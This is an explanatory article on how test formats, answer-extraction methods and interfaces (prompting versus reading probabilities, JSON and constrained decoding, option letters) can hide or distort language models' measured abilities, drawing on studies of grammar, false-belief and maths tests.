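# Do unusual output formats and interfaces make language models look less capable than they are?

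## What a failed test can and cannot show about a model

A language model is a computer program that reads text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it, and every test presents questions in a particular format and counts only answers given in a particular format. When researchers keep the same questions but change the format, the score often changes, sometimes by a lot. They disagree about what such a change means.

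Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested models on pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", where only the first is grammatical. In one version of the test, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, 1 or 2. In the other, they measured the probability the model assigned to each sentence and counted the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence was more probable. Models tended to do better on the second version, and the difference was largest for models with few parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and little training. So a small model can answer the question incorrectly even when it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

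### Basic terms

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, calculating each from the text before it. Writing out intermediate reasoning (chain of thought) before the answer can help because the model can then use those steps to calculate what follows.

The output format is the form an answer must take to count. Hu and Frank's question required a single digit. Other tests require an option letter, a full list of moves in a puzzle, or a JSON object. JSON is a notation that programs use to exchange data, and it has strict rules about brackets and quotation marks. A program usually grades the answers, and a right answer with a missing bracket may get no credit.

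A model's interface is how it receives a task and acts on it. For a quiz, this is a text prompt and a text reply. For a video game, it might be a grid of numbers going in and button presses coming out, connected by software that someone has to write, called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of the task. How the harness is designed can change what a model appears able to do. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the cooperative card game Hanabi, where models failed to coordinate until explicit reasoning and verification steps brought them to reasonable play.

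A format gap is the difference in a model's score when only the format or interface of a task changes.

### Competence and performance

The usual way of thinking about gaps between ability and test results comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's idealized knowledge of a grammar, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a real occasion. Native speakers of English sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday". They follow "The dog who bit the cat barked" easily but get lost if the sentence has two more clauses in the middle. Nobody concludes that they lack the rules for past tenses or relative clauses, because limits of memory and attention explain the trouble well enough. Other failures do reflect missing knowledge, as when someone who speaks only English cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin.

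These examples come from *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, in which the psychologist Firestone (2020) argued that people comparing humans with machines had almost entirely neglected the distinction between performance and competence. He took his method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without seeming to care about gravity, which might suggest that they don't expect things to fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating one. They did expect objects to fall, but poor control of their hands had hidden it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never start speaking English, but that could be because of their vocal tract, so researchers brought up a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign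 Language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, even though signing didn't depend on his vocal tract.

Firestone wanted machines to get the same treatment, which he called a "species-fair" comparison. An experimenter can impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on humans, or fit the task to each separately. The closest case to an output format involves image classifiers that label patches of visual noise as, say, a crossword puzzle. The classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot give a more sensible answer such as "grey bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same images with a similarly short list of labels, people chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

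Some failures survived this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine image-recognition networks on simple visual relations, and all nine stayed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, which people learn from about six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The label list can't explain this difference, since there were only two labels and people had the same two. Firestone read the result as a real difference in ability, but allowed that a more accommodating test could still change that conclusion.

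His definition of competence as what a system *knows* is open to the objection that machines know nothing. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, which *Computational Linguistics* published in 2026. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Ideal conditions might include room to write out the working, a few solved examples or a calculator. Each addition makes it easier to credit a model with the competence, and the definition sets no obvious limit on what can be added.

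Linguists' distinction between competence and performance may not apply to language models at all. In humans, many failures have temporary causes, and the ability returns once an experimenter removes them. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, accepts that clumsy ways of extracting answers or unequal testing conditions can make a model look worse than it is, but he does not think this amounts to the same distinction. A closer match would be a model that contains a working procedure for the task while another process inside the network keeps it from showing in the output.

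### Auxiliary demands and auxiliary oversight

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires in addition to the ability it is meant to measure. In Hu and Frank's example, using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into stories about shopping adds a demand on reading without changing the arithmetic. They argue that a test with fewer auxiliary demands is a purer measure of the ability, and not necessarily a more lenient one.

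Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure on a test of some competence *always* shows that the model lacks that competence. They complain that machine-learning researchers readily suspect a model of scoring well without having the tested ability, for instance because it memorized the answers, but seldom suspect that a model has the ability despite scoring badly.

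They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor, of which task demands are the most familiar. They also use the grammar question as an example. They count it as a demand because it lowers scores, and as auxiliary because explicitly judging a sentence is conceptually separate from tracking whether it is grammatical. Part of the problem is that a step people barely notice, such as having to answer "1" or "2", may not be trivial for a model.

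Another kind is a limit on how much computation the model can do before it answers. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat an internal step a variable number of times before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf show what it does with a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, and then needs larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few repetitions, the model favours "jars". After more, it switches to the correct answer, "glow sticks". Only the amount of computation changes between the two answers.

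They call the remaining kind mechanistic interference. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network developed a general procedure for these sums but still got new ones wrong, because answers it had memorized earlier in training interfered. Its scores recovered fully only after further training removed the memorized answers.

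Comparisons with humans can also mislead, because people and models are often tested under different conditions. One study found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

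Auxiliary oversight is related to what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the habit of discounting a model's *success* because the model didn't reach it the way a human would. They argue that a model can add if its algorithm works for any numbers, even if no person uses that algorithm. A table of memorized sums would not qualify, because it fails on any sum outside the table. Their criterion is how general the method is, and resemblance to human thinking is a poor guide to that. The same reasoning applies to formats, since a layout isn't neutral just because people find it natural.

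### How an output format can reverse a ranking

A bit of arithmetic shows how much damage an auxiliary demand can do. Suppose a test has 100 questions and accepts answers only in JSON. Model A knows 80 of the answers, in the sense that it would get those 80 right in any form it could manage, and it produces valid JSON 70% of the time. Model B knows 60 and produces valid JSON 95% of the time. The grader gives a point for an answer that is both correct and valid, and lucky guesses don't occur. The expected scores are:

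- Model A: 100 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 56
- Model B: 100 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 57

Model B comes out ahead, although Model A knows a third more of the answers. The test has reversed the order of their knowledge.

Multiplying a model's accuracy by its rate of valid JSON is legitimate only if the two are independent, meaning that the model is just as likely to produce valid JSON on a question it knows as on one it doesn't. Under that assumption, dividing the model's score by its share of valid answers recovers its accuracy. Model A got 56 of its 70 valid answers right, or 80%, and Model B got 57 of 95, or 60%.

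Without independence, the 80 questions Model A knows and its 70 valid answers can overlap on as few as 50 questions or as many as 70, so its score can fall anywhere in that range. Model B's score can fall anywhere from 55 to 60, so either model could score higher. The correction also becomes unreliable, because accuracy among Model A's valid answers could be anything from 71% (50 of 70) to 100% (70 of 70), when the true figure is 80%. Independence is not a safe assumption in practice, since a hard question may call for a long answer, and a long answer has more places for a bracket to go missing.

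The scores of 56 and 57 are still valid measurements. A company that needs JSON from the model tomorrow, with no chance to repair it, should mildly prefer Model B, but the scores don't show that Model B knows more.

### Two readings of a format gap

One possible explanation for these gaps, which Hu and Frank put in terms of probabilities, is that the odd format hides an ability the model has. Once a model has read a problem, it has a probability for every possible continuation, and those probabilities are the same however the researcher uses them. If the researcher lets the model write freely, the test samples one continuation, and it may miss the right answer because of the sampling method or because that answer's absolute probability is low. If the researcher directly compares the probabilities of a few candidate answers, the right one may score highest. On this view, a model can fail the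 free-writing test even though it has the information the test was meant to detect.

The first part of the opposing thesis is that an ability that comes and goes with the format is narrower than its defenders claim, since a general ability should survive a change of wording or layout. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss the example of the "reversal curse", in which models that learned in training that A is B often can't answer questions about B. They name a celebrity's parent correctly but then fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Yet models easily reverse such facts when they appear in the prompt. A defender can fairly say that the models grasp that the relation runs both ways, and a critic can fairly say that they can use what they learned in training in only one direction. It is more accurate to say that models can reverse facts in the prompt but often fail to reverse facts learned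 in training than to say simply that they can or can't reverse facts.

Second, the easier format may itself help the model pass. In one puzzle that Hu and Frank used, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the easier version of their test, the model passes if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. A model that can't do the algebra would still have an even chance of passing if it had no bias toward either answer. In free writing, it would have to come up with $1.50 itself. By supplying the two candidates, the researcher has already solved the problem and ruled out nearly all the wrong answers. Hu and Frank acknowledge that answer options can also introduce distortions. They cite West and colleagues (2024), who found the opposite pattern, with models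 generally better at producing answers than at choosing between them. Hu and Frank suggest that deliberately tricky options may explain this result. Which format is easier can evidently depend on how the options are written.

Much of the disagreement is about what the test was supposed to measure. If the claim is that a model tracks grammar, the probabilities it assigns to sentences are better evidence than its answers to questions about grammar, because answering questions is an auxiliary demand, separate from the ability being tested. If the claim is that a model can tell a user which sentence is correct, a wrong answer is a failure even when the probabilities are good. People can keep disagreeing about a gap between formats if they never state precisely which claim they are testing.

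### Why a hidden ability needs its own evidence

Every test demands something beyond the ability it targets, so a defender can always blame a failure on one of those other demands. If that were enough to excuse the failure, no result could ever count against a model. A failure alone can't show whether the model lacks the ability or the format blocked it, because both may produce the same wrong answers. The claim that the model has the ability despite failing therefore needs separate evidence. The infants' staring provided such evidence, but researchers found none for Nim.

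Van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The behavioural level is what a model does on tests, including tests in another format. This evidence is the easiest to get and the easiest to misread, since a model can pass by using memorized answers or superficial cues. At the representational level, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the network's internal activity. A probe's success can mislead, because a powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself and a network can hold information that it never uses. At the mechanistic level, researchers alter the internal activity and check whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues (2023) did this with a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its activity, and when they edited that internal position,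 the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

Evidence that strong would do much to settle an argument about a hidden ability, but it is scarce. It requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so outside researchers mostly obtain it for small models and narrow tasks. Developers sometimes run such studies on their own large models, but these are hard to replicate independently. For models working inside a harness, van Duijn and colleagues found very little evidence beyond behavioural tests. Claims that a format has hidden an ability in a leading commercial model therefore rest mostly on giving the model the same content in another form and checking that the new form did not reveal part of the answer.

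## Grammar and false-belief tests: asking a model against reading its probabilities

Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing grammar, asking the model and reading its probabilities. The two methods sometimes give opposite results for the same model, and researchers disagree about which to believe. They have a similar disagreement about tests that use stories about characters with false beliefs.

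### One pair of sentences, tested both ways

A minimal pair is a pair of sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The verb has to agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer.

To test the model by asking, a researcher puts one of the sentences into a prompt with a question such as "Is this sentence grammatically correct?" and records whether the model answers "Yes" or "No".

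Reading the probabilities takes some arithmetic. A model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these. Researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying many small numbers. For a sentence s made of the tokens w₁ to w_N:

log P(s) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

The vertical bar means "given". Here is the sum for the two sentences about keys, with invented numbers, natural logarithms and one token per word:

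| Part of the sentence | "… are here" | "… is here" |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | −20.00 | −20.00 |
| Verb | log 0.20 = −1.61 | log 0.04 = −3.22 |
| "here" | log 0.02 = −3.91 | log 0.03 = −3.51 |
| Total | −25.52 | −26.73 |

The grammatical sentence has the higher total, so the model passes. The first five words cancel out, and the rest makes the grammatical sentence about 3.3 times as probable as the other. Neither total means much alone, since even the grammatical sentence has a probability of only about 8 in a trillion.

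The same model could still answer "Yes" when asked whether each of the two sentences is grammatical. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would have learned just as much about sentence structure, but it couldn't answer the question.

### How far the two methods disagree

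Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the methods on three Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. If a model's answers matched its predictions perfectly, it would give "are" the same probability after "The keys to the cabinet" as after a prompt that quoted those words and asked what comes next.

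The researchers ran four experiments. In one, the model had to predict the last word of a sentence, and in another it had to choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"). The other two used 735 minimal pairs from existing grammar tests. In one, the researchers showed the model a single sentence and asked whether it was good English. In the other, they showed it both sentences of a pair and asked which was better. Each experiment also had a version with no question, in which they read the model's probabilities directly.

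Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best score. Hu and Levy list a few exceptions, all in the word tasks. The more a task and its prompt differed from plain next-word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its own probabilities.

Part of the gap in the single-sentence experiment arises because the probability method compares two sentences, while the prompt showed the model only one. When the prompt showed both, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance, but reading the probabilities was still more accurate.

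A small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese had the opposite result, which shows that reading probabilities can also underestimate a model. On pairs of Chinese sentences, one GPT-3.5 model scored 60% by the probabilities it assigned and 80% when asked directly. Hu and Levy suggest that a model tuned mainly for English may assign unreliable probabilities to a Chinese sentence on its own, and that the extra Chinese text in the prompt may have helped.

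### The dispute over 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, got a prominent negative result by asking models whether sentences were grammatical. They tested eight grammatical phenomena, including adverb order and clauses nested inside other clauses, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They put every sentence to each model ten times, giving 800 judgments per model. The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT.

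Accuracy was 59.0% for davinci2, 55.6% for davinci3 and 57.0% for ChatGPT, where guessing would give 50%. The models heavily favoured "yes", which made up 89.1% of davinci3's answers. Since half the sentences were grammatical, davinci3 must have accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and about 84% of the ungrammatical ones, so it was only slightly sensitive to the difference.

The answers also changed from one repetition to the next. On average, about two of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the majority answer, out of a possible five. Keeping only each model's majority answer raised accuracy on the grammatical sentences but lowered it on the ungrammatical ones, so it didn't help. Dentella and colleagues argued that people's answers can vary because they get tired and distracted, but a model that had learned a rule should apply it every time.

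Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the tested feature, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except nested clauses, where people also did badly (47.1%). The higher a sentence's probability relative to its partner's, the more people accepted it, with a correlation of 0.74 for davinci2 and 0.67 for davinci3.

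They also questioned the answer key, which marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of the human participants accepted sentences like it. Other supposed errors used "themselves" for one person, which some speakers may accept.

The most informative part of the reply is a smaller experiment that relied only on asking. Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact instructions that people had seen in the original study. Those people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models had written free-form replies. With the new instructions, the lean towards "yes" disappeared for every model except davinci2. Both davinci models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, even by the disputed answer key.

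The davinci models scored near-perfectly when their probabilities were read and near randomly when they were asked, so they do have a format gap. GPT-4 showed no such failure. The low accuracies of 2023 therefore apply to models of that period and aren't good evidence today that language models can't judge grammar when asked.

### Does a probability difference measure grammar?

Leivada, Dentella and Günther were not persuaded. They argued that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison is already unlike a person. If probability reflected grammar, grammatical sentences should score above some cut-off and ungrammatical ones below it. A sentence may also be improbable just because its words are rare or it describes something odd.

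In their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues accept that no such cut-off exists and explain why. They treat a sentence as the result of a message someone wants to express and a small chance, ε, of a grammatical slip in expressing it. With some simplifying assumptions, the log probability of a grammatical sentence s with message m, and of its ungrammatical partner s′, come to roughly:

- log P(s) ≈ log P(m)
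- log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

A corrects for the number of possible slips and for similar messages, and is assumed to be constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m), so the difference depends on the slip. If the two sentences don't share a message, log P(m) doesn't cancel, and a common message with a mistake can easily be more probable than a rare message without one. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

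They tested this on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English. When they pooled all the English sentences and scored each by its probability, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after correcting for sentence length and word frequency. On matched pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it isn't huge, and 80% is well short of the near-perfect scores on the 80 disputed sentences.

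One of their examples shows that changing a single word may not be enough. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. A test can guard against this kind of error by including the reversed pair as well. For example, "that chair" should be more probable than "that chairs", and "those chairs" should be more probable than "those chair". A model that always gives the more common noun a higher probability will get one pair right and the other wrong.

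The complaint that a probability may never influence anything the model does is harder to answer. The linguist Roni Katzir, whose argument Hu and Levy discuss, holds that a model's behaviour is its competence. People can recover from a slip if they have more time, but in his view more time doesn't help a model. Hu and Levy instead propose treating sentence probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. They point out that examples in the prompt, or room to write out reasoning, can correct a model's errors.

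The complaint doesn't hold for writing, at least, because a model produces text by drawing tokens from these same probabilities. A model that favours "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" will usually write "are". That preference may not guide its answers to questions, though, and for the davinci models it mostly didn't. Their probabilities are therefore good evidence that they could write grammatical English, but not that they could proofread it.

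### Small models and young children

If the difficulty is in answering the question, it should shrink as models become more capable. Hu and Frank took this prediction from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word. Slightly older children may fail a test because they misunderstand the question, can't hold several facts in mind or can't suppress a tempting response. Such demands hinder younger children more, and Hu and Frank expected them to hinder smaller models more too.

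The study compared a harder format with an easier one on four tasks. For grammar and word prediction, it compared asking the model with reading its probabilities. The word-prediction passages came from LAMBADA, a collection in which a reader needs the whole passage to guess the last word. For number patterns and trick puzzles such as the chair and the coat, it compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose from given answers.

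The 13 models came from five families and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. For the tasks with right and wrong answers, the researchers measured the gap in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as a rise from 90% to 96%, so large models don't appear to have a small gap just because their scores are near 100%.

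The gap shrank with model size on three of the four tasks. The trend was clear for number patterns (p = 0.009) and word prediction (p = 0.005) but borderline for grammar (p = 0.046), where two model families stayed close to chance at every size when asked. Training had a similar effect. In one 7-billion-parameter model tested at ten points during training, progress on number patterns and word prediction appeared earlier in the easier format than in the harder one.

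On the trick puzzles, the gap did not reliably shrink as models got larger. The small models assigned slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but far more to other answers, so they could pass a test that compared only those two without being close to solving the puzzle.

The parallel with children also has a limit, which Hu and Frank acknowledge. Psychologists can describe a child's difficulty in terms of memory or attention and study how these develop. For models, Hu and Frank called a format less demanding when it resembled the training task or narrowed the choices. A model trained to predict words is likely to do best when the test is word prediction. It is more interesting that the gap narrows as models grow, because the definition doesn't guarantee that.

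### False beliefs and the word "thinks"

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether a child understands that someone else can believe something false. In a classic story, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out, she moves it to a green one. A child who understands Maxi's point of view will expect him to look in the blue cupboard.

Early work on language models produced conflicting results on false-belief tests too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski found GPT-4 solved about as many of these problems as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the problems that removed the false belief. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 failed to take the change into account.

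Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, looked for the same weakness without asking questions. They gave 17 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) unfinished stories and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible locations as the next word. The 192 stories were variants of 12 scenarios. In half of the stories, the main character was away when the object moved and so had a false belief, while in the other half the character saw it move and had a true belief. The last sentence began either "X *thinks* the book is in the" or "X *goes* to get the book from the". The right answer was the same with either wording.

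The wording made a large difference. These are the accuracies for base versions of the OLMo 2 models. The models' training data is public, and the researchers searched it to confirm that it didn't contain the stories. The averages are calculated from the researchers' figures, and guessing would give 50%.

| Parameters | "goes": false belief | "goes": true belief | "goes": average | "thinks": false belief | "thinks": true belief | "thinks": average |
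|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 77% | 51% | 29% | 75% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 100% | 52% | 56% | 69% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 90% | 72% | 94% | 19% | 56% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 75% | 79% | 98% | 35% | 67% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion model got 94% of the false-belief stories right, above the 83% that people achieved, but only 19% of the true-belief stories. It mostly chose the place where the object had started, whether or not the character had seen it move, so a test of false beliefs alone would have made it look better than people. The 7-billion model had the opposite problem with "goes". It chose the object's current location almost every time, so it got 4% of the false-belief stories right and 100% of the true-belief stories, scores that could each be mistaken for total failure or mastery if reported alone.

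Kouwenhoven and colleagues think the cause is how people use the verb. Writers tend to use "Alex thinks" when Alex may be mistaken and "Alex knows" when he isn't, so a model could learn to expect a contrast with the facts after "thinks". To test this, they took the average difference in internal activity between the "thinks" and "goes" versions of 11 scenarios and added it to the model's activity on the twelfth. In the 7-billion OLMo 2 model with instruction training, this raised accuracy on false-belief stories with "goes" and lowered it on true-belief stories with "goes". Subtracting the difference had the opposite effects. This is causal evidence that the wording matters, but it comes from one model and two verbs.

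So reading probabilities doesn't guarantee a neutral test. It removes the question, but the last few words of the story remain, and they can change the score by 50 percentage points or more. The result also doesn't show that the models have no grasp of belief, because the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 79% with "goes", and a fixed preference for one location cannot produce that score.

The problem also affects newer and larger models. Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) and, according to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, found that the effect of "thinks" grew with model size. In Kouwenhoven's own sample, training models to follow instructions reduced the contrast between the wordings, while training them for reasoning increased it. However, the test handicapped the reasoning models because it compared the two locations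 immediately after the unfinished sentence, which left no room for the written reasoning they had learned to produce first.

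## Answers forced into JSON, option letters and fixed templates

When a test accepts answers only in a set format, a model capable of answering correctly can be marked wrong for three reasons. The grading program may fail to find the correct answer in the text. The instruction to use a format may change what the model writes, including how much reasoning it writes out. Some systems enforce the format with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format and may block one needed for the correct answer. Early studies often measured these effects together, and later ones have tried to separate them.

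### Right answers that the grader misses

The simplest graders search for a fixed pattern, such as "The final answer is" followed by a number. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a grader that searched for this phrase, which the prompt had asked for, on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They also graded the answers with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, which read each reply and picked out the final answer.

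| Model | Correct when Claude read the reply | Correct by fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.8% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.3% | 25.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.4% | 10.4% |

Llama-3-8B beat both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash when the replies were scored with the fixed pattern, but ranked well below both when Claude read the replies. Coding tests that reject correct programs have a similar fault.

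A model can also misread answers. Tam and colleagues used Claude to read theirs and called it a "perfect text parser", but they chose it because it agreed best with GPT-4 Turbo, the model they had compared with human readers. Will Kurt, who works for dottxt, a company that sells software for structured output, rechecked one batch of their recorded answers in *Say What You Mean*. In that batch, Llama-3-8B had to join the last letters of several names. A strict pattern marked 35% of the answers correct, Claude marked 57%, and a looser set of patterns that also accepted answers such as "e-S-S-E" for "ESSE" marked 61%. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after looking at what the strict one had missed, so 61% isn't an independent estimate, but the strict pattern clearly missed many correct answers.

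In first-token scoring, researchers grade a multiple-choice test without reading the model's reply. They record whichever option letter has the highest probability of being the reply's first token. This is a narrower measure than the sentence probabilities used in grammar tests, because it depends on a single token. Chat models often begin with a sentence instead of a letter. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 95%, "A" 2% and "C" 1%. The researcher records A, but the model might have gone on to write "The answer is C". *My Answer is C* (Wang et al., 2024) compared first-token scores with chat models' written answers and found that the two disagreed on more than 60% of questions in the worst cases. The written answer is better evidence for a chat model, because it is the only one users see.

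### How constrained decoding works

A schema is a list of the fields that a JSON object must contain and the kind of value that goes in each. Constrained decoding software turns the schema into a set of rules and applies them each time the model produces a token:

1. The model calculates a probability for every token it could produce next.
2. The software works out which of those tokens could continue a valid JSON object and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
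3. It divides each remaining probability by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token from the ones that remain, adds it to the text and starts again.

One of the problems Tam and colleagues used is about Eliza, who earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. She worked 45 hours, so she earned 40 × $10 + 5 × $12 = $460. Suppose the schema begins with an answer field that must hold a number. With invented probabilities, and treating each number as one token, the step looks like this:

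| Next token | Before the software intervenes | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Let" | 0.80 | 0 |
| "450" | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| "460" | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Without the schema, the model would probably have started with "Let" and worked the problem out. The schema forces it to give a number immediately, and its most likely guess is what Eliza would earn with no extra pay for overtime. Putting the answer first removes the chain of thought. The schema may well have a reasoning field after the answer field, but whatever the model writes there comes too late to change the answer.

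Tam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, a setting that some companies offer to make a model reply in JSON. On a puzzle about last letters, the model put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply. It scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in plain text.

Leaving out the reasoning field can lower scores similarly. In the preprint *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 hard competition maths problems. GPT-4o scored 17% when asked for JSON with only an answer field, 59% when the JSON also had a reasoning field, and 56% in free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did no worse with the answer-only JSON. Fan requested the format without enforcing it, so the Claude models may have written their working before the JSON, or they may not have needed to.

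The worst result came from function calling, in which a model replies by filling in the inputs to a program. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply this way, it usually gave an answer without writing out its steps, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. When Fan let the model choose whether to do so, it made a function call on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

### *Let Me Speak Freely?* and the reply from dottxt

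Tam and colleagues ran the first systematic study of whether strict formats make models worse at reasoning. They tested five main models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, using nine combinations of prompt wording. They compared plain-text answers with three alternatives: asking the model for JSON or a similar format, using JSON mode, and having the model answer in plain text and then convert its answer.

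These are the averages for three of the models. GSM8K and Last Letter, the puzzle about names, are reasoning tasks. In DDXPlus, the model chooses a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases.

| Task | Model | Plain text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
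| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Last Letter | Llama-3-8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |
| DDXPlus | Llama-3-8B | 12.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |

The researchers concluded that strict formats generally hurt reasoning but can help with classification, perhaps by limiting the model to the permitted answers. But Gemini did better on Last Letter when they asked for JSON, and Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than when they only asked for JSON in the prompt.

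They also concluded that unreadable replies weren't the main cause. That is convincing for Llama on Last Letter, where the score fell by 42 points but only 0.15% of the JSON replies were unreadable. It is less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K. Its score fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when they asked for JSON with particular fields, and 60% of those replies were unreadable. When they asked for JSON without naming any fields, it scored 87.0%. The drop to 23.4% was probably mostly due to unreadable JSON rather than worse maths.

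Kurt mainly objected that the prompts were unequal. The plain-text prompt explained how to answer. The JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter contained only the instruction "You must use the tool", without mentioning JSON, the fields or any particular tool. The worked example for the plain-text version had two names, although the questions had four. Kurt wrote new prompts that showed the required fields, and ran Llama-3-8B with and without constrained decoding. With constrained decoding, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects, in which the model tracks objects as they change places.

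The complaint about the prompts is right, but the rerun supports less than Kurt claimed. It covered one model, and a gain of four points on the 150 Last Letter questions is only six questions. The software also allowed only answers of exactly four capital letters, which prevented wrong-length answers that the model could still give in the other condition.

Dylan Castillo, a developer, repeated the rerun and found another problem, which he described in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. Kurt's "unstructured" prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON, so on those two tasks Kurt tested whether enforcing JSON hurts performance, but not whether asking for it does.

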